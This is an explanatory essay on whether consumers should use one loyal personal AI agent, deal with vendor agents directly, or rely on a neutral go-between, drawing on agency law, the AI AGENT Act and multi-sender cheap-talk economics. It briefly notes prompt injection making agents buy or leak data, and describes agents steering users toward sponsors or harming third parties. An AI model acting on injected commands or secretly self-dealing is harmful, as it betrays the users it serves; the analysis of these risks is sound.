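# One personal agent or many: how users should deal with AI agents that serve different interests

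## Who AI agents work for when a user meets several of them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can search shops, fill in forms, negotiate a price and pay. A chatbot can help someone draft an email, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled through websites to order groceries or book flights (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025).

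Shops, platforms and lenders also run agents, so someone buying a washing machine or comparing loans may meet software that works for the other side. They could have one agent of their own deal with all the others, talk to each firm's agent themselves, or rely on a go-between that serves both sides. To choose sensibly, they need to know who each agent works for, which is harder to establish than the word "agent" suggests.

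An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. A personal agent represents the user to everyone else. A vendor agent acts for a seller, platform, lender or other party whose interests may differ from the user's. An agent's provider is the company that builds or runs it, whoever its principal is. Muse is a personal agent whose provider is Meta, which launched it in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a "secure, private personal AI agent". Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, is a vendor agent.

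Few people let an agent do the buying yet. Agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to the chief executive of the consultancy Accenture Song, who thinks the share could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, 2026). Growth has been fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the payments firm's own network of merchants, puts orders placed by agents over the Thanksgiving weekend at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, mostly because the starting number was tiny. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to US shops, but this traffic consists of people who clicked a link in an AI service and may well have made any purchases themselves.

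### "Agent" in software and in law

In computing, an agent is a system that takes a goal, plans steps and carries them out, while in law an agent is one party to a relationship between two people. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law. It defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another's interest within the scope of a task, as lawyers and financial advisers often must. The fiduciary's duty of loyalty forbids putting their own interest, or a third party's, ahead of the principal's.

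Software can do much of what a legal agent does without owing any of these duties. Riedl and Desai (2025) found in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists' idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one, and that computer science has given too little thought to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. Cheong, Hua and colleagues go further in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. They reserve the capitalized word "Agent" for the legal kind, which excludes AI agents in most current settings because they have no assets to lose or reputation to protect.

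Giving software orders does not make someone its principal, as two cases in an earlier version of that paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, show. In one, a traveller tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The software follows the traveller's instructions, but the traveller is at best a third party, an outsider with whom the airline deals through its agent. In the other, a first-time author signs up with an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch manuscripts to publishers. The author may well have a legal agent, but that agent is the company, not its AI agents.

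### A householder with a failing boiler

Suppose a householder's old boiler cuts out every few days in December. She wants reliable heat within a week and can spend at most $7,000, of which she has $3,000 in savings. She meets four vendor agents while looking for a replacement. Two belong to rival boiler makers, A and B. The third belongs to a marketplace that sells both makers' boilers, and the fourth belongs to a lender that finances home improvements.

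Maker A's agent gains if she buys an A boiler, and gains more if she takes the larger model with a service plan. Maker B's agent gains in the same way from the sale of a B boiler. The marketplace collects a commission on either boiler, so its agent has little reason to prefer one unless it carries a higher commission, but the marketplace loses out if she buys from a maker's own site. The lender earns interest whichever boiler she chooses, and does better from a bigger loan over a longer term, provided she can repay it. If a local engineer could keep the old boiler going through the winter for $600, none of the four would earn anything from her finding that out.

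Retailers already have large sums at stake in their shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales last year, about 2% of its business. Walmart reported that people who used its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than its average customer. The Walmart figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, since people with long shopping lists may be the most likely to ask for help. But it does show why a retailer would want customers to use its own agent.

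### How loyalties come to diverge

A vendor agent's allegiance is easy to guess, but a personal agent's can be less clear. It is supposed to work for the householder, yet other people usually pay for it, write its instructions and train the model it runs on.

Constantin reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) that Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that it keeps Muse conversations away from its enormous advertising business. For now this separation is a company policy, which Meta could change. Meta has promised a confidential version in which it could not observe what happens inside a user's workspace, so the system itself would enforce part of the separation.

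Agents also come with standing instructions, typically a block of text that the model reads before the conversation begins and that the user never sees. The boiler marketplace might use these to tell its agent not to discuss other shops. If the householder then asks where else she could buy the same boiler, her request conflicts with the marketplace's instructions, and the model needs a rule for which to follow. In versions of its Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave) from before an October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI ranked its own instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Ranking developers above users makes sense because no shop would deploy an agent that any customer could talk into a 90% discount. The same ranking also lets a developer limit what the agent will do for the customer.

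The trainer's influence comes earliest and is the hardest for a user to inspect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and by its own account plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and end users. A lawyer would find this use of the word strange, but it fairly describes how these systems work.

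Cheong and colleagues give the fullest account of this layering. A model trainer sets the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. A host runs the model on its computers and applies its own policies and filters. A developer builds the harness, which is the set of instructions, tools and memory that turns the model into a working product. The user then types a request. If the householder's personal agent came from her bank, for instance, the bank might have built the app on a model that a second company trained and a third company hosts. She would be the last of four parties to influence how the agent behaves, and the only one who couldn't read the other instructions. Outsiders can influence it too, by hiding commands in a web page, as a dishonest seller might, because the model processes the page's text much as it processes a request.

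The law of agency starts from a simpler case, in which one agent acts for one principal in dealings with a third party. One could object that human agents don't always fit this model either, since a broker has an employer, a commission schedule and colleagues with clients of their own. Cheong and colleagues accept this, but reply that the law can still divide such an arrangement into separate relationships, each with one principal and one agent who owes that principal duties. These relationships are hard to separate with an AI agent, because the provider both gives it orders and, through training and filtering, builds the judgement with which it interprets everyone's orders, including the user's. That description seems right, but it leaves open whether the law should treat the provider as the agent, as the LitAI case suggests it might.

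Always giving the user the final say would not make everyone better off. *Agents Aren't Agents* borrows the term "AI henchman" for a system that carries out its user's commands even when they are illegal or harmful. If a user told her agent to invent a second salary on a loan application, the lender would benefit from limits that someone else had already set on the agent. An agent that also answers to its provider may favour the provider's business partners over the user, but the same divided loyalty protects other people from the user.

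Disloyalty is also different from incompetence, though the two can look the same to a user. An agent that recommends the wrong boiler may have a hidden sponsor, or it may never have asked how many bathrooms the house has. Visa recently sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs, or even in a suitable suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or didn't ask whether the television had to work for gaming.

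### Three ways to arrange the purchase

LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes a distinction MIT researchers draw between two kinds of shopping agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes with the platform, like rented shoes at a bowling alley, and may never mention a competitor's product. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, who takes it from site to site. The distinction is useful, but many parties shape any agent, so even a bring-your-own agent doesn't belong entirely to its user. The householder could bring her own agent to the purchase, go without one, or use one that both sides share.

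With **one personal agent**, she talks to that agent and it talks to the other four. She tells it about the $7,000 ceiling, the savings and the deadline. It then asks makers A and B, the marketplace and the lender for offers. A competent agent would tell them the size of the house but not the ceiling. The vendor agents see only what it sends them, plus whatever their firms already know about her. The personal agent sees her finances and all the offers, while she sees what it reports back, perhaps a shortlist of two boilers and a loan. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* outlines a similar customer-service agent and notes that if the user contacts the business separately, the agent won't know unless someone tells it. If she phones maker A and wins a discount, her agent could go on negotiating from the old price.

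In this arrangement, who decides depends on how much the user delegates. She can ask for a recommendation and make the purchase herself, or let the agent buy within limits. Muse is somewhere between the two, since a separate system lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential.

In **direct dealing**, the householder has no representative. She talks to four vendor agents separately, and each sees only what she types into its own window. Maker A's agent learns of B's offer only if she mentions it. Only she sees all the offers together, so she has to compare them herself, working out whether A's longer warranty is worth giving up B's lower price and whether the marketplace's figure includes installation. No one filters what the agents tell her, including skilled sales pitches. She makes the final decision and all the smaller ones along the way, such as how much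 to reveal to the lender before it quotes a rate.

A **neutral intermediary** is a go-between that owes duties to both sides of a transaction. The householder would give it her ceiling and her deadline, and the makers and the lender would give it the lowest terms they could accept. Only the intermediary would see both sets of figures, and it might use them to propose boiler B at $5,400 with a loan of $2,400, which she and the sellers could each accept or refuse. A personal agent could press for the lowest possible price on her behalf, but an intermediary couldn't, because it would also owe the seller fair treatment. Under American agency law, anyone who serves several principals needs the informed consent of them all. The marketplace's agent also stands between buyer and seller, but it isn't neutral, because it acts for the marketplace, which earns its commission only when she buys there.

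She could combine these, for example by having a personal agent shop for the boiler and speaking to the lender herself. Her options also depend on which agents the sellers allow. Retailers differ on how much access to give outside agents, and Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, LaMontagne reports. If the boiler marketplace also blocked outside agents, the householder's personal agent could still collect offers from the makers and the lender, but she would have to visit the marketplace herself.

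## The case for one accountable personal agent

If a buyer sends her own agent to deal with all the other agents, one participant in the purchase works only for her. The argument for this arrangement has four steps, and the example of the householder with the failing boiler illustrates each in turn.

She first tells her agent everything relevant to the purchase, including her budget, her deadline, her dislike of debt, and that she may sell the house in two years. The agent can then work out that she would get little from a ten-year service plan. It can also look into the $600 repair, which the vendor agents have no reason to mention.

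The agent then tells each vendor only what that vendor needs to know. The lender needs her income and the amount she wants to borrow. But neither the lender nor the makers need to know that she must have heat within a week, which they could use to charge her more.

Her agent compares the offers by total cost. Suppose maker A quotes $6,300 with installation and maker B quotes $5,200 without it. If a local fitter charges $1,300, boiler B costs $200 more once installed. Her agent can calculate this total for every offer, including the warranty and loan interest, while each maker's agent benefits from quoting whichever figure makes its own boiler look best.

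Finally, she has one party to hold to account. If she talked to four vendor agents and ended up with the wrong boiler, she would struggle to blame any of them, since none was working for her. The provider of a personal agent has agreed to work for her and can keep a record of what the agent saw and chose. Without this accountability, it would be rash to confide in the agent, because its owner would owe her nothing.

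The standard terms of consumer AI services currently accept no fiduciary duties in general, according to *Loyal Agent Evals*, Loyal Agents' framework for testing agents against legal standards. Disclaimers and caps on liability leave the user with the risk of relying on the output, and paying for a premium tier generally doesn't change this. People who argue for one accountable agent are therefore arguing for new products and new law, as well as for a way to choose an agent.

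### Agent advocates and platform agents

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) begins by distinguishing intermediaries in three ways. An intermediary can represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. It can serve the people it connects or serve itself. It can just carry messages, or it can decide what the two sides are able to do with each other. The paper describes today's big platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and set the terms on which everyone else meets. A "platform agent" is an AI agent that works the same way, controlled by a company that runs a platform or hopes to. An "agent advocate" represents only the user.

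Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default. Platform companies already have the users and data on how those users work. They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. They also stand to lose their position if a rival's agent comes between them and their customers. If smaller firms try to build such an agent, the platforms can buy or undercut them.

The harm would come from an agent that knows the user well and controls what the user sees. Targeted advertising mostly works on averages. A company shows an advert to millions of people, and very few click. An agent that had handled someone's email, shopping and money for years would know them more as a close friend does, and its owner could use that knowledge to manipulate them individually. People can still get around platforms today, for instance by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host or doing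 their own research. Someone who leaves all this to a platform's agent has fewer chances to notice that it favours products from its owner or from vendors who pay.

An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see and control what it did. It could read a platform's pages and pass on the useful part without the tracking and adverts. It would still depend on some service to match buyers with sellers, but it could watch that service for predatory behaviour and move to a better one. Kapoor and colleagues care about power as well as price, because two parties who can meet only through a self-interested intermediary are subject to its arbitrary power. They escape that power if each has a faithful representative.

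Getting there would take open technical standards, public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, and regulators willing to stop platforms from shutting advocates out. Independent models matter because a platform that supplies a model can use its licence to forbid agents that take revenue from the platform's business. Kapoor and colleagues also propose credentials that link each agent to a person or company who can answer for it, and clearinghouses, independent servers that would check deals between agents for fraud and collusion.

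They concede that many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, just as hundreds of millions use platform chatbots even though alternatives exist. They also concede that a company that starts out building advocates may later change direction because of the same profit motive that drives the platforms. They reply that platform agents and advocates are two ends of a spectrum, and that any movement towards the advocates' end helps. This is a reasonable guide for policy, but it doesn't help an individual user much, because she can't easily tell where her own agent sits on the spectrum or notice when it moves.

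### A duty of loyalty for the companies behind the agent

The law could make that movement a breach of duty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that companies that train or deploy consumer agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty. The duty would fall on the companies because nobody could enforce it against software. Common-law agency requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, so courts probably won't impose the duty on their own, and the brief therefore calls for legislation.

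Their example of a company with mixed motives is Amazon. In 2025 it introduced an agent that could buy from other retailers' sites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app, and in May 2026 it made this part of Alexa for Shopping. The service gives shoppers more choice, but it also keeps them on Amazon, which can collect data on their purchases from competitors and has a reason to steer them towards its advertisers. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives.

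One could require Amazon to tell users about its conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure has value but leaves the conflict in place. It works for a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to judge what she reads, and who can go elsewhere. Someone using an agent may never see the options it passed over. Suppose an AI travel agent books a hotel that pays its provider a commission. A notice that the provider "may earn commission" wouldn't tell the traveller that there was a cheaper hotel with better reviews next door. If she has let the agent act without asking her, it might also click past the notice itself.

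The brief therefore keeps disclosure and adds three obligations about conduct. Companies could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's explicit agreement before the agent took certain high-stakes actions or acted in sensitive fields such as finance.

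The data rule does not depend on harm to the user. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. By the same reasoning, the provider of a shopping agent could not mine its users' purchases for competitive intelligence, even if no user paid more as a result.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also narrow the proposal by applying the duty only while an agent acts with authority a user has delegated to it, and only within that task. They would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where companies already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders, so an agent handling the householder's loan might come under the duty years before one handling her boiler.

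Consumer Reports also argues for building loyalty into each layer of a system. If the company that trained the underlying model had taught it to prefer certain brands, it would not be enough for the company deploying the agent to tell it to be loyal to its user. This is one reason for the Stanford brief to name developers as well as deployers.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed legal version of the idea is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft that Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released on June 29. In the accompanying statement, he wrote that AI agents "must be accountable to the people they serve" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

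Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. Its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists the same title, cited statutes and length (25 pages) as the draft, so the text probably wasn't rewritten wholesale, though single clauses may have changed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists duties in S. 5051 that closely match those in the draft. The bill was pending in the Senate's commerce committee when the firm wrote in July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

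Warner's draft gives every user of a large online platform the right to designate "1 or more" custodial user agents. These are software agents that the user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform within stated limits, and the user can withdraw that authorisation. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The householder's agent could enter a large marketplace on the same terms as she could, but a boiler maker or a local lender would probably be too small to have to admit it. Because the draft allows more than one agent, she could appoint one for shopping and another for money.

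Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the access right to a 1968 ruling that made US telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. Platforms would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. They could charge for unusually heavy use, in proportion to what it costs them, and refuse agents that fail their security standards. A platform that refused an agent would have to explain why, report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and give the provider time to fix the problem; the suggested period in the draft is 14 days. The provider could also appeal to the FTC. A platform that connected its own agent would have to give competing agents an equivalent connection.

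In return for access, agents would take on duties. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in its position. It could use personal data only as the task reasonably required, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. It would also have to log its actions in real time and show the user the log on request.

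Another clause limits how far an agent can delegate its authority. The householder's agent would need her express and specific permission to have another company's specialist agent handle the loan, and she could withdraw that permission. The specialist would then owe her all the same duties. This stops a provider from evading its promise of loyalty by contracting the work out to someone who isn't bound by it.

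No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive any of these duties. Warner's rule is stricter than that of Genasci Smith and colleagues, who would let a company use data for other purposes if the user gave informed consent. It protects people who click "agree" without reading. But it also prevents people from knowingly trading some data for a free agent, so more users would probably have to pay.

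How agents could make money is less clear than the duties suggest. The draft mentions only fees from users. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, also lists contextual advertising and affiliate links as possibilities, provided that the agent doesn't put its own interests above the user's. But an affiliate link pays the provider when the user buys, which is the temptation a duty of loyalty ought to remove. A contextual advert depends on what the user is asking about at that moment, so it's hard to see how an agent could choose one without using her data for advertising, which the draft forbids.

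Providers would register with the FTC before their agents used a platform's interface. The FTC could let them register by self-attestation, vouching for themselves, and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. As written, this seems to let an agent work for almost six months before anyone checks it. An independent body could also certify an agent, and the law would then treat it as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. A user who ran an agent purely for herself would count as a provider and have to register, which is an odd burden on the people who come closest to having a true agent advocate.

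The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the rules, or fine it, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The householder could complain to the FTC, but the draft bill gives her no right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also leaves open when an agent's actions legally bind its user, and who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. So the most developed proposal for an accountable agent makes the provider answer mainly to a regulator.

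### One provider on both sides of the sale

Suppose one company provides the householder's personal agent and also supplies maker A with its sales agent. The draft regulates how the personal agent behaves, but it would apparently let the company do both. It defines a provider as any entity that operates or offers a custodial user agent, and no clause bars a provider from working for vendors. Warner expects some providers to have a stake in the sale, because platforms could offer their own custodial agents, for which the FTC "may" write special terms. On Goodman's reading, Amazon could keep offering Alexa but would have to make it act in the shopper's interests.

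Whether that is enough depends on the wording. The loyalty clause forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense. If the householder's agent steers her to boiler A because maker A is also the provider's client, the provider and maker A benefit, but the agent does not. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, since otherwise it would forbid almost nothing. The wording fits maker A less well, although the ordinary duty of loyalty covers conflicts with a third party's interests as well as the fiduciary's own. The householder might have to rely instead on the bans on foreseeable harm and on acting against her reasonable expectations. Those should cover a recommendation that costs her an extra $800, but a slight bias between two boilers of similar merit would be harder to prove.

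The limit on passing authority doesn't help much, because an agent that bargains with another of the provider's agents hasn't passed it any authority. The data clause helps more, since it would forbid the provider to give her $7,000 ceiling to maker A's sales agent. But the draft doesn't require the provider to keep the two operations apart. It sets an independence test for certification bodies but not for providers. The FTC could not recognise a certification body that any single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue.

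The provider also could not solve the problem by asking the householder's permission, as a human agent with a conflict often can, because the duties apply even if she consents. It could run both agents only as long as hers stayed fully loyal to her. A single agent that balanced the buyer's interests against the seller's would be less clearly allowed, because a price above the lowest available might count as a foreseeable harm even if she had asked for a neutral go-between. Warner could close most of the gap by extending the loyalty clause to cover benefits to the provider, its affiliates and its other clients.

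### Proving disloyalty

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, sympathises with Warner's aims but doubts that anyone can yet enforce them. A log might record that the householder's agent looked at twelve boilers and recommended boiler A, but not why. Models can produce an account of their reasoning, but Goodman warns that investigators can't rely on it. She also warns that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to the agent responsible. She doesn't think these problems are insurmountable, because legal requirements can push technology forward if capable institutions back them.

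Her point about the user's interests is harder to answer. People want things that conflict, such as a low price, good looks and a clear conscience, and an agent often has to guess which matter more to them. If it picks a boiler that costs $400 more because it inferred that the user hates noise, the choice could be good judgement, an honest mistake or a favour to a sponsor. Goodman expects a plausible but mistaken guess to be hard to distinguish from self-dealing.

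For a single purchase she is probably right, which weakens the promise that the user will have one party to hold to account. But if a provider's agent recommended its partner's boiler to thousands of households with quite different needs, while other agents rarely did, honest error would be an unlikely explanation. The draft already holds a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations, and certifiers would assess agents periodically. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see most breaches and each one does them little harm. So holding one agent accountable requires an inspector who can compare how it treats many users.

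In Warner's scheme that inspector is the FTC, and Goodman questions its independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman suggests that the registration requirement in particular may assume too much independence. A commission that decides which agents may enter the largest platforms also decides who may represent consumers there, and a President who can dismiss its members could influence that decision. Independent certifiers would reduce this problem only slightly, since the FTC would choose which ones to recognise.

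Kolt, who co-wrote the case for agent advocates, is wary of single-minded loyalty. Goodman reports that Kolt found applying the fiduciary duty to AI agents isn't at all straightforward and would require mechanisms in both the design of agents and their regulation. A perfectly loyal agent can also harm other people. The householder's agent might get her heat sooner by booking five installers for the same morning, keeping whichever came first and canceling the rest, but four small businesses would lose a morning's work.

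Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that agent advocates don't address fraud, collusion or cascading failures among agents, and look to other safeguards for these problems. Warner's draft offers few. It would let a platform shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity, and it would have a group of federal agencies develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government. The duties it creates are owed only to the user. A workable duty of loyalty would need limits like those on human agents, who may bargain hard for a client but may not lie or break the law for one.

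### Data and power in one agent

The first step of the argument, telling one agent everything, creates a risk that grows with time. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that broad access to a person's data makes an agent more useful but also lets it work out things the person never disclosed. From bank records, messages and appointments, it might infer an illness, cognitive decline, money trouble or immigration status.

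Such an agent is also an attractive target for attackers. Davis Wright Tremaine warn that commands hidden in a web page (prompt injection) could induce it to make unauthorised purchases or reveal confidential information. A successful attack on the householder's personal agent could expose all her affairs, whereas each of the four vendor agents would know only a part if she dealt with them directly.

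Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend that the law limit agents to the data and access that each instruction requires, and that agents use short-lived credentials for a single task. An agent arranging a boiler repair doesn't need to read her messages. These limits would make a breach less damaging, but they are hard to reconcile with an agent that knows all her preferences. Running the agent on her own computer would keep her data from a company, though Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that this would be technically infeasible for some time.

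Leaving the agent could also be hard. Kapoor and colleagues predict that today's narrow agents will merge, at least from the user's point of view, into a single "digital concierge" that handles almost everything she does online. They see this as a danger of platform agents, because years of accumulated knowledge would make the service much better than any newcomer's and so lock the user in. A loyal concierge would accumulate the same knowledge, so its provider could raise the subscription price or let the quality decline and still keep many users.

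*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a summary of Senator Mark Warner's AI bills by his office, promises that users will be able to change agents freely. The draft bill would deliver only part of this. A user could dismiss her agent, collect the log of what it had done and send a new one to the same platforms. An AI service with more than 50 million American customers would itself count as a large platform, so the new agent could enter her account with the old provider and read whatever she could. It could not take anything the old agent had learned about her but never displayed, and a smaller provider would not have to let the new agent in.

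Even a faithful agent that a user could leave at any time might slightly narrow the range of things she chooses. Goodman cites the legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who worry that an agent trained on someone's past shopping will keep that person's tastes from changing. People find out what they want partly by choosing things, and a householder who has always bought gas boilers might never hear about heat pumps from such an agent.

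A user could use the right to appoint "1 or more" agents to limit the information any one of them has, by having one provider's agent do her shopping and another's handle her bank accounts. But the shopping agent would then have to bargain without information about what she could afford.

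## The case for dealing with several rival agents directly

Someone who deals with vendors' agents directly doesn't need any of them to be loyal to her. She knows that each one works for somebody else, and she relies on rival agents to reveal what each firm would rather hide. If she is buying a boiler, maker A's agent has no reason to tell her that its model is noisy, but maker B's agent does. She also avoids having one company handle all her affairs, and no single agent decides which offers reach her.

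Courts rely on much the same idea when they set a prosecutor against a defence lawyer. Economists have tried to determine when it works, and their answers depend on what the rivals want and what they can reveal.

### What biased advisers reveal

In the simplest case, only one number is unknown, such as the size of boiler a house needs. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) describe a decision maker who consults two experts. Both know the right figure, but each wants her to choose a figure that is too high or too low by a certain amount, called the expert's bias. They advise her publicly, one after the other, and she then makes the decision she thinks best.

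The experts never reveal everything they know. In one example, the right figure lies between 0 and 1, and one expert wants the decision-maker to choose a figure 1/40 too high, while the other wants it 1/9 too high. She learns only which of four ranges contains the right figure, and the widest range covers about two-thirds of the scale. When both experts are biased in the same direction, as in this example, the more biased one adds nothing useful to what she could learn from the other alone. She always gains by consulting both if their biases run in opposite directions, unless both are so biased that neither reveals anything.

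The householder's four vendor agents all lean toward a larger boiler, since each gains if she buys one. If the model is right, she should listen to whichever agent has the least at stake and ignore the rest. A contractor who insulates houses would give her a more useful second opinion, because he gains if she needs a smaller boiler.

She can learn more from rival agents when the decision has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two experts can then reveal everything, however far their interests are from hers. Suppose she must choose both a size and a brand. The lender's agent gains from a bigger bill but has no stake in the brand, while maker B's agent gains from selling brand B but earns the same on every size. If both know the answers, she can ask the lender's agent about brands and maker B's agent about sizes.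 Battaglini's result also covers cases where the agents' interests don't separate this neatly, as long as the experts report at the same time and their biases point in different directions.

People do worse than this in practice. In a laboratory version where full revelation was possible in theory, Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found that advisers usually conveyed only part of what they knew, and many exaggerated. A shopper also has to guess at each adviser's bias because she can't see anyone's commission schedule, though this may matter less than one would expect. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, studied a decision maker who is unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases. They found that whenever full revelation is possible, it is possible in a form that tolerates small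 deviations.

These models take the experts' knowledge as given, but someone has to gather it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider a decision maker who can't see how hard her advisers work and can pay them only according to the decision she reaches. She does better with two opposed advocates than with one unbiased investigator, because the advocates either find more information or cost her less. An investigator who found equally strong evidence for boiler A and boiler B would leave the decision unchanged, so pay that depends on the decision can't reward both searches. Advocates avoid this problem because each makes the case for only one boiler.

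This result counts against the personal agent. An agent on a flat subscription resembles the lone investigator, because its provider saves on computing costs if it searches less. But as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the decision maker can commit to the payments, and the householder doesn't set the makers' commissions. Those commissions reward each maker's agent for building the case for its own boiler, but nobody earns anything by building the case for the $600 repair.

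Competition can leave buyers worse informed than collusion would. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies, each selling a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug would work for them, or reveal nothing. If both reveal nothing, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both reveal everything, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither reveals anything. If the companies colluded, both would reveal everything, because each would sell more that way.

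However, each company can speak only about its own drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never leaves people less informed than collusion would, whatever the companies want, if and only if each company could reveal as much alone as all of them could together. For this guarantee to hold for boilers, maker A's agent must be able to reveal boiler B's breakdown record. Published reviews and test results make this easier, but an instruction not to discuss competitors rules it out. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can bury a rival's information under useless messages, which is doubtful for software that can write without limit.

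Having more sellers can help a customer even if each one describes only its own product. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models sellers competing for one customer. They disclose more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure as it goes to infinity. Even a second seller may help. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*) found that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

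### Market alignment

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply this line of work to AI agents in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask when a user who can consult only disloyal agents can do as well as she would with a perfectly loyal one.

In their model, each provider first fixes a conversation rule that determines how its agent replies to anything a user might say. The user learns all the rules and decides how to question the agents. She talks to each agent privately for a limited number of rounds, combines what she hears with what she already knows, and acts. The providers care about what she does and choose their rules accordingly. They study equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.

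The central condition is market alignment, which holds when some weighted mix of the agents' aims comes close to the user's own aims. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, of taking action a when the state of the world is y. Let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to agent i. Market alignment with error ε requires non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ, adding up to at most 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state:

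|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The proofs require only that some weighted mix of the agents' aims closely matches the user's. No single agent's aims have to be close to hers, and she doesn't have to know the weights or calculate the mix. Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies are in the market, the favouritism cancels out and the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's.

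The same thing can happen with boilers. Suppose boiler A is worth 0.5 to the householder, boiler B is worth 0.7 and a repair is worth 0.4. Each maker's agent shares her values, except that it adds 0.3 to its own brand and subtracts 0.3 from its rival's.

| Option | Householder | Maker A's agent | Maker B's agent | Average of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
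| Boiler B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Repair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

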